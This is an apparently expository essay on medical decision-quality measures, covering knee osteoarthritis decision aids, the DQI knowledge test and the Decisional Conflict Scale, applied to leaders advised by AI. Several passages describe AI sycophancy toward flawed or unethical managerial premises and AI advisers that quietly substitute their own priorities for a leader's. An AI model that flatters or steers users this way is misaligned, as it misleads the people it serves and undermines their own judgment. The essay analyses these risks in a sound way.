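# Measuring whether an advised choice fits the chooser's own values: decision-quality instruments from medicine and their use for leaders advised by AI

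## What medicine counts as a good decision, and why the question arises for leaders advised by AI

In health research, decision quality means how far a decision is informed and fits what matters to the person making it, whatever the outcome. Researchers developed the idea, and questionnaires to measure it, largely to test whether leaflets, videos and programs about a medical choice help patients choose well. The idea is also relevant to executives who now take strategic advice from AI systems, because an executive who follows such advice may be acting on their own priorities or on the AI's, and the two cases look alike from the outside.

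### Leaders and their AI advisers

An AI system that faithfully carries out a person's orders also carries out that person's mistakes. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) argues that having a human in the loop gives no protection if the AI accepts a manager's flawed premise without question. To test for this, the researchers planted flawed premises in business decision tasks, including unethical directives such as an order to fabricate a root-cause report in time for a client's deadline. They recorded whether the model adopted the premise, pointed out the flaw but still tried to comply, or refused to go on without clarification.

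One remedy is an AI that judges its instructions. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people expect a good subordinate to consider whether an order is reasonable, ethical and legal, and argues that designers should build ethical constraints into AI subordinates. Such constraints would stop the worst orders, though they would help less with an order that is legal and ethical but still a mistake judged by the leader's own values.

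One proposal is therefore to work on the leader's judgment directly. *AI as IA* (2025) treats AI advisers as the next step from tools like GPS, and predicts that if very capable advisers on moral questions become possible, so will advisers on prudence (roughly, how to manage one's own affairs well). In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber calls for trusted AI advisers on very large strategic questions, such as how rivals could cooperate to prevent runaway AI. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build them to push a set policy, because that would destroy trust in them. According to Smith School of Business' *Do Chatbots Expand or Narrow Leaders’ Perspectives?*, many executives already supplement the advice of trusted associates with chatbots, and some replace it.

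An adviser can become the real decision-maker even though the leader still signs the decision. *AI as IA* raises the possibility that people will consult several AI advisers with different goals and then balance their advice, perhaps with help from a moral AI adviser. A leader's priorities enter the decision through this balancing, so a leader who hands that over too does little more than sign.

Leaders may not notice if an AI's advice distorts their value judgments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, identified users who had sent AI-drafted messages in their personal relationships and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The study found no case in which a chatbot had demonstrably distorted a user's value judgments. However, its method detects harm only when users recognise it and tell the chatbot, and the paper notes that such distortion can happen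 without awareness. Asking leaders whether a decision felt like their own has the same weakness. A better test would compare the decision with a separate record of what the leader cares about, and medicine has tests of roughly that kind.

### Doctors, patients and the knee

Doctors usually know far more than their patients about the options, and for a long time they largely made the decisions themselves. A signed consent form does not show that this has changed. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, cite an argument that traditional consent procedures fail to inform and engage patients when there are several reasonable options. They describe an alternative called shared decision making, in which the clinician supplies evidence, the patient supplies values, and the two decide together.

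Shared decision making matters most for preference-sensitive decisions, where the options are all acceptable and the best one depends on how the chooser weighs their benefits and harms. Knee replacement for osteoarthritis, a painful joint disease, is a good example. Guidelines recommend starting with information, exercise, physiotherapy, medication and, where relevant, weight loss, then surgery if those fail. About 20% of patients have continuing pain or are dissatisfied after a knee replacement, according to *Adaptation and Implementation of a Shared Decision-Making Tool*. But surgery brings more relief on average. In a randomized trial of 100 patients, summarised in *Surgical Versus Non-Surgical Treatments for the Knee*, people who had a replacement followed by 12 weeks of non-surgical treatment were better off at 12 months than people who had the non-surgical treatment alone.

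That average does not determine the right choice for any one patient. Two patients with equally bad knees can choose differently and both be right. One who most wants to be rid of the pain may accept the risks of an operation, while another who dreads complications, or finds the pain bearable, may keep to exercise.

People with the same condition differ in whether they want surgery. *Change in willingness for surgery and risk of joint replacement* followed 55,059 people with hip or knee osteoarthritis through an education and exercise program. Seventy percent were unwilling to have surgery both before and after the program, 14% were willing both times, 10% went from willing to unwilling, and 6% went from unwilling to willing. Those who became unwilling had milder symptoms after the program than those who stayed willing, so some may have changed their minds because the joint hurt less. A change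 in preference during a period of advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice imposed the new preference.

### What a decision aid contains

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that states the decision, gives evidence on each option and helps the patient work out what matters to them. *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* (Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues, 2006) stresses that an aid should supplement, not replace, the conversation with a clinician. It says aids should also help patients see how uncertain the evidence is and tell the clinician what they value.

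Alberta Bone and Joint's *Patient Decision Making Tool for Knee OA* compares surgery with no surgery in two columns. The no-surgery column states that this choice avoids the risks of an operation and that a targeted exercise program reduces pain by about 27%. The surgery column states that all or almost all pain goes within six months and that most people return to many of their activities. Confluence Health's *Knee Osteoarthritis* (2016) adds a short quiz, with questions such as how many of 100 people will have a serious complication within three months of the operation. The patient then rates, from 0 to 10, the importance of relieving the knee pain and of other reasons for and against surgery. Researchers call this rating exercise values clarification. Other aids use different formats, and several of the 44 studies of knee aids in the review *Shared decision-making and patient decision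 aids in knee osteoarthritis* used a 44-minute video with a printed booklet.

Such aids have become common. Elwyn and colleagues counted about 15 in 1999 and more than 500 by 2006. *The Meaning of Screening* reports that the 2024 update of the main evidence review pooled 209 randomized trials with over 107,000 participants.

A decision aid gives advice, so it can also steer a patient's choice. Elwyn and colleagues welcomed changes in how many people choose a treatment when the aid is unbiased and corrects poor understanding or neglect of patients' preferences, but they worried about changes that come from bias or inaccuracy. That worry led researchers to found the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration in 2003. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest standards, which came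 out of two rounds of voting among 202 participants from 26 countries, including patients. Seven criteria determine whether something counts as a decision aid, ten more are essential to reduce biased decisions, and another 54 might improve an aid.

The options presented can bias a decision before anyone makes a recommendation. *Patient decision aids*, a content analysis of a small random sample of aids that met the IPDAS standards, found that many present only two options. In the most troubling cases, the aid effectively offered one option and grouped every alternative as not having it. The Alberta tool partly follows this pattern by putting exercise and weight loss in one column headed by the advice not to have surgery, although it describes them separately. A leader who sees only the two plans an AI adviser has drawn up faces a similar risk.

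### Why outcomes cannot judge a decision

Sepucha and colleagues give several reasons not to judge a decision by its outcome. A preference-sensitive decision usually has no clearly superior option whose better results could serve as the standard. The decision is also a bet, which should be judged by its odds when the patient made it.

Suppose ten patients with the same knee condition and the same priorities all choose knee replacement, knowing that about one person in five has lasting pain or is dissatisfied afterward. About two of them will be disappointed. Judging the decisions by outcome would count eight as good and two as bad, even though all ten patients made the same decision for the same reasons. The bad results are no reason to think those two patients chose badly, though they may be a reason to improve the operation.

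Outcome scores also need a single standard for everyone, such as length of survival. But some patients turn down chemotherapy because avoiding severe side effects matters more to them than living somewhat longer. A score based on survival would count their choice as a failure even when it was what they wanted.

When AI advises a leader, the company's results also can't show whose priorities a decision reflected, because the company may do well after a decision that reflected only the AI's priorities, or badly after one that reflected only the leader's.

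### Informed, consistent with values, carried out

If a decision can't be judged by its outcome, it has to be judged by features of the decision itself. The most influential standard of this kind comes from a model of an "effective decision" that O'Connor and O'Brien-Pallas published in 1989. In O'Connor's later wording, such a decision is informed, consistent with the person's values and congruent with behaviour. Marteau and colleagues adapted this in 2001 to define an informed choice as one "based on relevant knowledge, consistent with the decision-maker's values and behaviourally implemented". They thought existing measures mostly tested knowledge alone.

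For the knee patient, each condition can fail separately. She may not know how often complications occur. She may know the figures and care most about avoiding an operation, yet agree to one because the surgeon seemed keen. Or she may decide on surgery for good reasons of her own and never have it.

The 2006 IPDAS paper defined decision quality as the extent to which patients' decisions are consistent with their informed values. Sepucha and colleagues require that the patient know the relevant facts and that the chosen option match what matters most to that patient. This reference calls that match values-choice concordance, though many papers call it congruence. The IPDAS definition differs from Marteau's in two ways. It treats quality as a matter of degree, whereas Marteau and colleagues classify each choice as informed or not. It also specifies informed values, meaning the values a person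 holds after learning the facts. When the adviser also supplies the facts, the adviser partly shapes those values.

Sepucha and colleagues distinguish decision quality from the quality of the decision-making process. In a good process, patients recognise that there is a decision to make, feel informed, feel clear about what matters to them, discuss it with their clinician and take part in deciding. Feeling informed differs from being informed, so they want factual questions to test whether patients are informed. The Decisional Conflict Scale, a widely used questionnaire, measures feelings. O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993) describes it as a measure of personal perceptions, including the feeling that a choice is informed, fits one's values and is likely to be carried out.

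Some researchers require more than a match between the choice and the chooser's values. For Bekker, Thornton and colleagues (1999), a decision is informed only if a reasonable person reaches it by reasoning, draws on relevant facts about the pros and cons of every available option, and chooses in line with their own beliefs. Suppose a leader knows the facts and approves an AI's recommendation without thinking about it, and the recommendation happens to suit the leader's priorities. This is an informed choice by Marteau's definition but not by Bekker's, because the leader did no reasoning. The right verdict depends on whether the worry is that leaders will end up with decisions they would reject or that they will stop making decisions themselves.

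### Values, attitudes, preferences and choices

All of these definitions depend on the word "values", which studies use loosely. The content analysis of decision aids distinguishes two of its meanings. Values are over-arching principles, such as freedom as opposed to dependency, while preferences rank the options. An attitude is narrower than a value and is a person's favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as having a knee replacement. The choice is the option the person selects.

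In the simplest case, a person's values, attitude, preference and choice all agree. A patient who values independence likes the idea of a joint replacement because it might let her walk to the shops again, prefers it to more exercise, and books the operation. But if she hears one bad story, she might turn against surgery and decline it, a choice that fits her attitude but not her values.

Questionnaires often miss that case. Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation*, observe that studies of screening tests usually measure values through attitudes, for example by asking whether a description of the test makes people feel for or against screening. When researchers cannot check who had the test, they often use people's stated intentions instead. Measuring attitudes is an understandable shortcut because it takes far fewer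 questions than measuring a person's principles. But a persuasive adviser can change both an attitude and the choice that follows from it, so that the two still match. The rest of this reference therefore uses "stated values" to mean what a person says matters in a decision, usually given as importance ratings, rankings or trade-offs.

### No agreed definition or measure

After more than thirty years of this work, researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) is an umbrella review, meaning a review of systematic reviews. The researchers searched four databases up to January 2024, screened 10,434 titles and abstracts, and included 16 reviews published between 2003 and 2021. The 15 reviews with accessible study lists covered 456 distinct studies.

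No two of the reviews defined the same concept identically. Some gave nearly the same definition to concepts with different names. One review's "informed choice" and another's "good decision" both meant understanding the facts and choosing in line with one's values, and both drew on O'Connor. Sprosen and colleagues concluded that there is still no consensus on how to conceptualise or measure informed choice. They rated 10 of the 16 reviews at high risk of bias, largely because those reviews had not assessed the quality of the studies they included. That omission does little to weaken a finding about how much definitions vary, though it would be a serious flaw in an estimate of how well decision aids work.

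In the largest review, 60 of 86 trials tested knowledge but only 13 checked whether choices matched values, even though the definitions require both. The umbrella review left out choices made on behalf of other people and all settings outside health care, so it excludes most of a leader's decisions on both grounds.

Ghanouni and colleagues doubt that informed choice is a single measurable event. They compare it to justice. It would be hard to score each trial as just or unjust by whether the jury weighed all the necessary evidence and the sentence fit society's values, because people would dispute which evidence was necessary, how well the jury had to understand it and what society's values are. Psychologists who study justice mostly measure how fair people think a process is, along several dimensions. For informed choice, Ghanouni and colleagues recommend a set of separate outcomes instead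 of a single verdict, with the answers to individual knowledge questions reported alongside any total.

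## Testing what the chooser knows

To test a patient's knowledge, researchers have to decide which facts the patient needs, which answers to accept and how many right answers are enough, even though factual questions have right and wrong answers. The Decision Quality Instruments (DQIs), a family of questionnaires that each cover one medical decision, show how researchers make those choices. Each DQI gives a knowledge score and a concordance score, which comes from separate questions about the patient's goals.

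### Building the test

Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) describe how they built the version for joint replacement in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*. They reviewed the clinical evidence, drew on focus groups of patients and listed the facts that seemed essential. Then 88 patients and 51 clinical experts rated these facts, and survey specialists turned the key ones into questions. An interviewer watched as ten patients filled in the draft and explained how they understood each question. The researchers revised the wording in response.

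After a larger trial, the researchers drop questions that work badly. When Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues tested a DQI on breast cancer surgery (*Measuring decision quality*, 2012), they flagged a question as too easy if healthy volunteers scored above 80% on it and too hard if doctors and nurses averaged below 50%. A question about the usefulness of imaging was dropped from the hip and knee test because only 43% of doctors and nurses answered it correctly.

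These rules suit a test meant to tell people apart, since a question everyone gets right cannot do that, but they are less suited to testing whether someone knows enough. A fact that nearly everyone knows may still be essential, so a score of 70% does not mean that a patient knows 70% of what she needs to know. The rules also remove facts that most doctors get wrong, even though those doctors' patients are likely to be misinformed about them too.

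### The hip and knee questions

Sepucha and colleagues tried the test on two groups of patients. The first group, surveyed by mail, was 382 people who had either had a joint replacement in the past two years or discussed one with their doctor and decided against it. Forty-five doctors and nurses answered the same knowledge questions. The second group was 127 patients in a randomized trial who were still deciding. All of them received a standard hospital booklet, and about half also received a decision aid, which was a video and a second booklet. The table gives four of the eight questions in shortened form, with the percentage of each group who answered correctly.

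| Question | Right answer | Surveyed patients | Doctors and nurses | Trial: no aid | Trial: decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can exercise help relieve the pain? | Yes | 57 | 72 | 77 | 93 |
| Is a blood clot in the leg a possible complication of surgery? | Yes | 87 | 100 | 77 | 85 |
| Of 100 people who have surgery, how many have a serious complication within three months? | Fewer than 5 | 43 | 69 | 44 | 74 |
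| How many people need the same joint replaced again in less than 15 years? | Less than half, or almost none | 48 | 91 | 41 | 67 |

Each question is worth one point, divided equally among its parts if it has several. "Not sure" counts as wrong. The score is the number of points divided by the number of questions, as a percentage. Anyone who answers fewer than half the questions gets no score.

Suppose a patient answers three of the five single-part questions correctly and ticks "not sure" for the other two, on serious complications and repeat operations. She also gets three of four parts right on what relieves the pain, three of four on the possible complications of surgery, and three of five on the side effects of painkillers. She scores 3 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 5.1 points out of 8, or 64%.

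Her score depends partly on whether the test offers a "not sure" option. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Hip and Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2014) says the developers later removed that option because they thought it better to make people guess. If this patient guessed at random on her two unanswered questions, she would have a one in four chance of being right about complications and a two in four chance on repeat operations, where two of the four answers count as right. On average, guessing would add 0.75 points and raise her score to 73% without any increase in her knowledge.

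The "not sure" option also affects comparisons between groups. On the question about serious complications, 38% of patients without the aid chose it, against 15% of those with it. Among patients who gave a definite answer, 71% without the aid and 87% with it were right, a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 30 among all patients. Part of the aid's apparent effect on this question was therefore that more patients were willing to answer, which could reflect knowledge or only confidence.

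The right answers can also change. In 2011 the accepted time for most people to return to their usual activities after surgery was three to nine months. In the current guide it is two to six months, so a patient who expects to need eight months would now be wrong.

### Evidence that the test works

There is no perfect measure of patients' knowledge to compare the test with, so the developers checked whether people who ought to know more scored higher, and they did. In the survey, doctors and nurses averaged 78% and patients 61%. In the trial, patients with the decision aid averaged 68% and those without it 54%. The scores were also fairly stable. When some of the surveyed patients retook the test four to six weeks later, the intraclass correlation between the two sittings was 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had aimed for more than 0.7.

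The trial result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an aid will raise scores on any test of what it teaches, whether or not those are the facts patients most need. The Foundation for Informed Medical Decision Making also both co-produced the aid and gave salary or research support to several of the people who developed the test. The survey result may not reflect what patients knew when they decided, because the typical patient had made the decision 11 months earlier. Some had probably forgotten things since then, and those who had surgery had learned about it from experience.

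A survey of doctors and nurses gives better support for the choice of questions. In it, 71% thought the set covered the key facts extremely well or very well. The share who called a question essential ranged from 50% for the one on side effects of medicines to 92% for the one on the likelihood of serious complications.

### Knowing that a risk exists and knowing its size

In the survey, 87% of patients knew that surgery can cause a blood clot in the leg, but only 43% knew roughly how often serious complications occur. A patient who knows clots are possible might believe they happen to one person in three, and turn down an operation she would otherwise want. Some definitions of decision quality therefore list "realistic expectations" as a separate requirement. Few studies check for them; in one of the reviews that Sprosen and colleagues cover, only 3 of 26 did.

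A Spanish trial on breast screening, *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, scored knowledge of concepts and knowledge of numbers separately, with 11 marks for each. In the pilot, people greatly overestimated how often screening helps and greatly underestimated how often it harms. The researchers then replaced the open numerical questions with multiple-choice ones. These are easier to answer, but the options give people an idea of which numbers are plausible, so they may hide the errors the pilot revealed.

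Patients sometimes know a risk better than clinicians do. Sepucha, Feibelmann and colleagues (2014), in *Development and evaluation of a new survey instrument*, tested a decision-quality instrument for bowel cancer screening. Among people who had used a decision aid, 82% knew that about 3 people in 100 die of bowel cancer, compared with 64% of physicians.

A patient can correctly repeat that 4 people in 100 have a serious complication and still have no sense of whether that is a lot. Ghanouni and colleagues cite research that distinguishes the exact wording or figure a person remembers from the gist they take from it. The hip and knee test covers key facts but, as its developers acknowledge, does not test deeper comprehension.

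### Setting a pass mark

Researchers need a pass mark to classify a patient as informed or uninformed, and they set it in several ways. *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening*, a trial with pregnant women, used the midpoint of the scale, counting more than 5 right answers out of 10 as good knowledge. The paper calls this a pragmatic decision and acknowledges that researchers could require full marks instead. Another trial, *Randomized Trial of Information for Older Women*, used the median score of its participants. At least half of any group scores at or above its median, so at least half would pass even if nobody knew much.

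For the hip and knee test, Sepucha and colleagues suggested setting the pass mark at the average score of people who had used a decision aid, which was 68%. This ties the mark to what patients can learn from a reasonable aid, but the mark then depends on the aid and the questions. The same method gave a mark of 84% on the bowel screening test, and only two of the 94 people recruited at community health centers reached it.

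Massachusetts General Hospital's *Informed, Patient Centered Hip / Knee Replacement Surgery* (2014) sets the passing mark at 60% on a five-question short form. The patient who scored 64% on the full test would pass if the mark were the midpoint or 60%, but with the same knowledge she would fail if it were 68%.

Small differences in wording also change how many right answers a patient needs. The protocol of one knee replacement trial, *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement*, requires at least 60% on the five questions, or three right answers. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, define well-informed patients as those who score above 60%, which taken literally means four right answers.

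The choice of pass mark can change a study's results greatly. Ghanouni and colleagues describe a breast screening study that used a 13-question test. Raising the pass mark from 8 right answers to 13 cut the share of women who counted as having made an informed choice from 88% to 19%. Ghanouni and colleagues doubt that data or expert opinion could ever produce a mark that everyone would have to accept, and they recommend analysing the scores without one. That is good advice for a trial, which compares how much groups know, but it helps less when a surgeon has to judge whether a patient knows enough to go ahead.

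### True but one-sided facts

A patient can pass the short form after hearing only one side, because all five of its questions concern surgery. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that surgery is the treatment most likely to relieve her pain, that about 80 people in 100 have less knee pain afterward, and that most people return to their usual activities within two to six months. These statements agree with the answer key. The surgeon says nothing about complications, repeat operations or exercise. The patient can answer three of the five questions, for a score of 60%. If she has the operation and says that she wanted it, the hospital's measure counts her decision as informed and patient-centered.

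The full test makes this harder because it includes questions about exercise, physical therapy and painkillers. But a patient could still get full marks knowing only that exercise can help some people, not how much it helps. An AI adviser that favoured one plan could prepare a leader for a test in the same way without saying anything false.

One remedy is to require some knowledge of each important subject. The protocol of the Spanish breast screening trial, *The effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, requires women to earn at least half of the marks, and at least one mark for numbers on each of three subjects: deaths that screening prevents, false alarms, and overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. A woman who had heard only about the benefits would fail. This is a better safeguard than a higher overall mark, which would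 still let strong knowledge of one side make up for ignorance of the other. But it works only for subjects the test covers.

### Who decides which facts matter

Experts and the public often disagree about what people need to know. When England's breast screening program revised its leaflet, academics generally wanted detailed explanations of the scientific caveats, while potential users found them distracting, according to Ghanouni and colleagues. In other research, some members of the public wanted leaflets to play down or omit the risks of screening to avoid putting people off, whereas many researchers think they have a duty to include those risks. Patients also disagree with one another. Sprosen and colleagues cite a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details.

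Developers of DQIs can reply that they have both patients and experts rate the facts, so neither group's blind spots alone determine the content. These consultations do change the instruments. After the ratings for the bowel screening DQI, the researchers added facts about how often people need each test and which tests require sedation. *Psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for medication decisions* reports that focus groups for a depression DQI showed that patients often decide about medication and counseling separately, so the developers wrote separate questions for each.

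The reply is somewhat persuasive, but joint rating can also remove facts that matter. Because of the ratings, the bowel screening researchers dropped a numerical estimate of how much screening improves disease-free survival, although a person weighing that benefit against the discomfort might well want to know its size. The researchers also still made the final choice themselves, keeping the question about deaths from bowel cancer even though only 17% of physicians rated it as essential. Ghanouni and colleagues therefore want researchers to explain why they chose each fact and to cite the evidence behind each right answer, so that readers can judge the selection.

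No panel can anticipate what matters to every patient. A gardener may care most about being able to kneel on the new joint, and she could answer every question on the hip and knee test correctly without knowing whether she will be able to.

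## Measuring how unsure the chooser feels: the Decisional Conflict Scale

The Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire of 16 statements, measures how unsure a patient feels about a decision. A patient may answer every factual question correctly and still be unable to decide between surgery and exercise, or may know very little and feel certain. Of the 86 trials of decision aids that Sepucha and colleagues reviewed, 47 used the scale, and only nine used the next most common measure of the decision-making process.

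### Where the scale comes from

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann developed the idea of decisional conflict, or uncertainty about which course of action to take, in their 1977 book *Decision Making*. The North American Nursing Diagnosis Association later made it a formal diagnosis. Its main signs include voicing doubt, wavering between options and putting off the decision. Some people also become tense or question their own values.

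According to O'Connor, part of this uncertainty comes from the decision itself. A knee patient weighing pain relief against a small risk of a serious complication will probably feel some conflict however well her surgeon prepares her. The rest comes from things a clinician can change. The patient may feel uninformed, unsupported, pressured, or unclear about what matters to her. O'Connor designed the scale to measure the uncertainty and these causes, so that researchers could evaluate decision aids and clinicians could fit their help to the patient. The first version grouped the statements into three subscales, as Katapodi et al. describe, and the current one has five.

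### Scoring the 16 statements

The patient first ticks the option she prefers, or "unsure". This answer does not count toward the score. She then rates her agreement with each statement from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". All the statements are worded positively, so a higher score means more conflict. The table shows the answers of an imaginary knee patient who leans toward surgery.

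| Subscale | Content of the statements | Her answers | Subscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | She knows the options, their benefits, and their risks and side effects | 1, 1, 1 | 25 |
| Values clarity | She is clear about which benefits matter most, which risks matter most, and whether the benefits or the risks matter more | 2, 3, 3 | 66.7 |
| Support | She has enough support, is choosing without pressure and has enough advice | 1, 1, 1 | 25 |
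| Uncertainty | She is clear about the best choice, feels sure and finds the decision easy | 3, 3, 3 | 75 |
| Effective decision | Her choice is informed and shows what is important to her, and she expects to stick with it and is satisfied | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 31.25 |

Her answers add up to 28. Dividing by 16 gives an average of 1.75, and multiplying by 25 converts this to a scale from 0 to 100:

28 ÷ 16 × 25 = 43.75

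Each subscore is calculated the same way, using only the statements in its subscale. For values clarity, her answers add up to 8, so her subscore is 8 ÷ 3 × 25 = 66.7.

The manual links scores below 25 with carrying out a decision, and scores above 37.5 with delaying it or feeling unsure about carrying it out. Someone who answers "agree" to every statement scores exactly 25. Someone who answers "agree" to half of them and "neither agree nor disagree" to the other half scores 37.5. This patient's score of 43.75 indicates raised conflict. Her subscores suggest that this is because she has not worked out what matters most to her, although she feels informed and supported.

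Researchers use different thresholds for significant conflict. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) used 25 in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, while *Women’s Experiences and Preferences for Service Delivery of Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing* used 37.5. A person who scored 30 would count as conflicted in the first study but not in the second.

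O'Connor and Légaré wrote a short version called SURE for everyday use in clinics. Its four yes-or-no questions cover whether the patient feels sure about the best choice, knows the benefits and risks of each option, is clear about which of them matter most, and has enough support and advice. Each "yes" scores one point, and a total below 4 indicates conflict. Among 1,474 patients facing treatment decisions, 96% of those who scored 4 had already made a choice, compared with 66% of those who scored 3. Lower scores added little information, since 65% of the 20 patients who scored 0 had also made a choice.

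### Reliability and what the scores predict

In *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), O'Connor tested the questionnaire on 909 people deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to different statements are with each other, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. Katapodi et al. report the low end as 0.58 for the same tests. When some participants answered again two weeks later, the test-retest coefficient was 0.81. The scale also distinguished people who had put off vaccination from those who had accepted or refused it.

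These results are good for a questionnaire about feelings, though O'Connor noted that the scale still needed testing on harder decisions. SURE is less reliable, with an alpha of 0.65 among the treatment patients and 0.54 among pregnant women.

High scores also predict some later behavior. The manual cites an unpublished meta-analysis by Qiao Sun, in which each unit of increase made people 59 times more likely to change their minds and 23 times more likely to delay. The manual does not define the unit, but it is probably one step on the five-point answer scale, or 25 points out of 100, because a single point could hardly have such an effect. Even then, these multiples are too large to accept without seeing the data.

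Becerra-Perez and colleagues provide more modest evidence from 258 pairs of patients and doctors at 17 Canadian clinics. Patients filled in the scale after a consultation, and researchers phoned them two weeks later to ask about regret. Among patients who had scored 25 or more, 22% reported moderate or strong regret, compared with 9% of those who had scored less. After adjustment for factors including the patient's age and education, the odds of greater regret were 3.42 times as high in the group with more conflict.

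Conflict and regret scores may be linked partly because the two questionnaires overlap. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors* measured both at the same time, after cancer patients had been fitted with a device for delivering treatment into a vein. It warns that doubt remaining after a decision may be much the same as regret. The two-week gap in the Canadian study only reduces this problem, because those patients also answered the conflict questions after deciding.

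What a score means depends on when it is measured. A score of 40 may be normal for someone who has just learned that she has a choice, but it is more worrying on the morning of her operation. Yet the review *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies did not report when in the decision they had measured conflict.

### How an adviser can lower the score

The main objection to the scale is that an adviser can make people feel better about a decision without making it any more their own. Suppose the patient who scored 43.75 sees a surgeon who tells her warmly and firmly that surgery is the obvious choice for someone like her. She learns nothing new about the operation and thinks no further about what she wants, but she now agrees with the three statements on values clarity and strongly agrees with the three on uncertainty. Her total falls from 28 to 14 and her score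 to 21.9, moving her from above the higher mark to below the lower one.

A leader who has discussed a plan with a confident AI adviser could also report feeling informed, clear and sure, even if the plan suits the AI's priorities rather than the leader's. Approval ratings have a similar weakness, since chatbot users tend to rate disempowering conversations more highly than others.

Two statements offer only weak protection against this. The first is that the decision shows what is important to the chooser. This comes close to values-choice concordance, but the chooser makes the comparison herself, so a patient who has absorbed her surgeon's priorities will agree with it. The second is that she is choosing without pressure. If she strongly disagrees with this but strongly agrees with the other 15 statements, she scores 6.25 out of 100, which counts as very low conflict. SURE has no question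 about pressure.

Evidence from patients supports the objection. In O'Connor's original study, people with lower conflict did only slightly better on a knowledge test. The correlation was −0.16, so the two scores shared less than 3% of their variation. Among 292 patients with knee osteoarthritis who answered SURE, 98% said they knew the benefits and risks of each option. Yet many patients in the trial of the hip and knee knowledge test, including some who had used a decision aid, did not know roughly how often serious complications occur. These were different patients answering different questions, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that the 98% knew as much as they said they did.

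Patients can also feel comfortable with decisions in which they played little part. In the Canadian study, trained coders used recordings of the consultations to rate how much the doctors did to involve their patients. The average rating was 24.7 out of 100, but the patients' average conflict score was only 12.1. Some patients may have had little to decide, since 45% of the decisions concerned follow-up care.

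People who accept an offer also tend to feel surer than people who refuse it. *Decisional conflict among patients who accept or decline participation* (2008) compared 250 adults with advanced cancer who had joined an early-stage drug trial with 65 who had declined. Those who joined had lower conflict on every subscale, and lower conflict overall by 0.42 standard deviations. In the study of prenatal testing, 3.5% of women who accepted the test had raised conflict, compared with 20.0% of those who declined. Judging from the reported figures, though, only about ten women declined.

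Neither study shows why. People who refuse may have had more doubts from the start, or refusing may be uncomfortable because it seems to go against what the clinic expects. If discomfort explains even part of the difference, a leader could feel surer after following an AI's recommendation partly because following it was easier than rejecting it.

### Whether conflict is bad

Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, call the aim of reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" and propose that designers of decision aids drop it. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, a review about people who decide on someone else's behalf whether that person should join a study, explains the reasoning behind this kind of objection. Conflict can lead people to deliberate properly, and it is a normal response to a complex decision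 under uncertainty. On this view, an adviser should help people tolerate uncertainty instead of trying to remove it.

The scale counts some accurate answers as signs of trouble. For example, one of its statements is that the decision is easy. A patient who assumed surgery was her only option may find the decision much harder once she learns what exercise could do for her, and her score would then rise because she understood her situation better.

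Careful thinking need not raise conflict for long, however. Bekker, Hewison and Thornton's *Applying decision analysis to facilitate informed decision making about prenatal diagnosis* reports a randomized trial with 117 women whose blood tests had indicated a raised chance of Down syndrome in the baby. The trial compared routine consultations with consultations structured by decision analysis, a method in which the chooser weighs the options and their possible outcomes. The women in the decision analysis group made more informed decisions, had a more realistic view of their risk, and had lower conflict over time. About four in five women in each group went on to have the diagnostic test.

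This trial counts against any general claim that hard thinking makes people feel worse. It does not rule out that the women felt worse temporarily while working through the decision, because they answered the questionnaires only after the consultation and again a month later.

Bekker has raised a similar concern about anxiety, another feeling that researchers use to evaluate decision aids. According to Sprosen and colleagues, Bekker concluded that anxiety is an inadequate measure of whether an aid works, and that little evidence links it to harmful consequences of decision making. Even so, 30% of the studies in a major 2017 review of decision aids measured anxiety.

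### What the subscales are good for

Defenders of the scale can reply that its purpose is to find out what help a person needs, and that the subscales do this better than the total. Another patient could score 43.75, like the knee patient, but be clear about her values and feel uninformed and pressured. For the knee patient, the manual suggests fuller descriptions of what each outcome would be like physically, emotionally and socially, and a chance to rate how much each one matters to her. For the other patient, it suggests information about the options and someone to guide her through the decision without pushing her toward one.

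The subscales also differ in how well they detect the effects of an aid. According to the manual, when researchers compare one form of decision support with another, scores on the informed subscale consistently differ by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Differences on the uncertainty subscale range from 0.06 to 0.3. The uncertainty subscale, which measures uncertainty most directly, is therefore among the least sensitive to the kind of support a patient received.

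Sepucha and colleagues limit the scale's role in another way, by counting its subscales as measures of the decision-making process, not of decision quality. This answers much of the objection, because a low score no longer counts as evidence of a good decision.

The reply works best for people who know they need help. A patient who reports that she feels pressured or unclear about her values has given her clinician a good reason to slow down. But the subscales cannot reveal a need she doesn't notice, as when she has never heard of a relevant fact or has taken over a priority from her adviser, so a high score is more informative than a low one.

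### Regret and satisfaction

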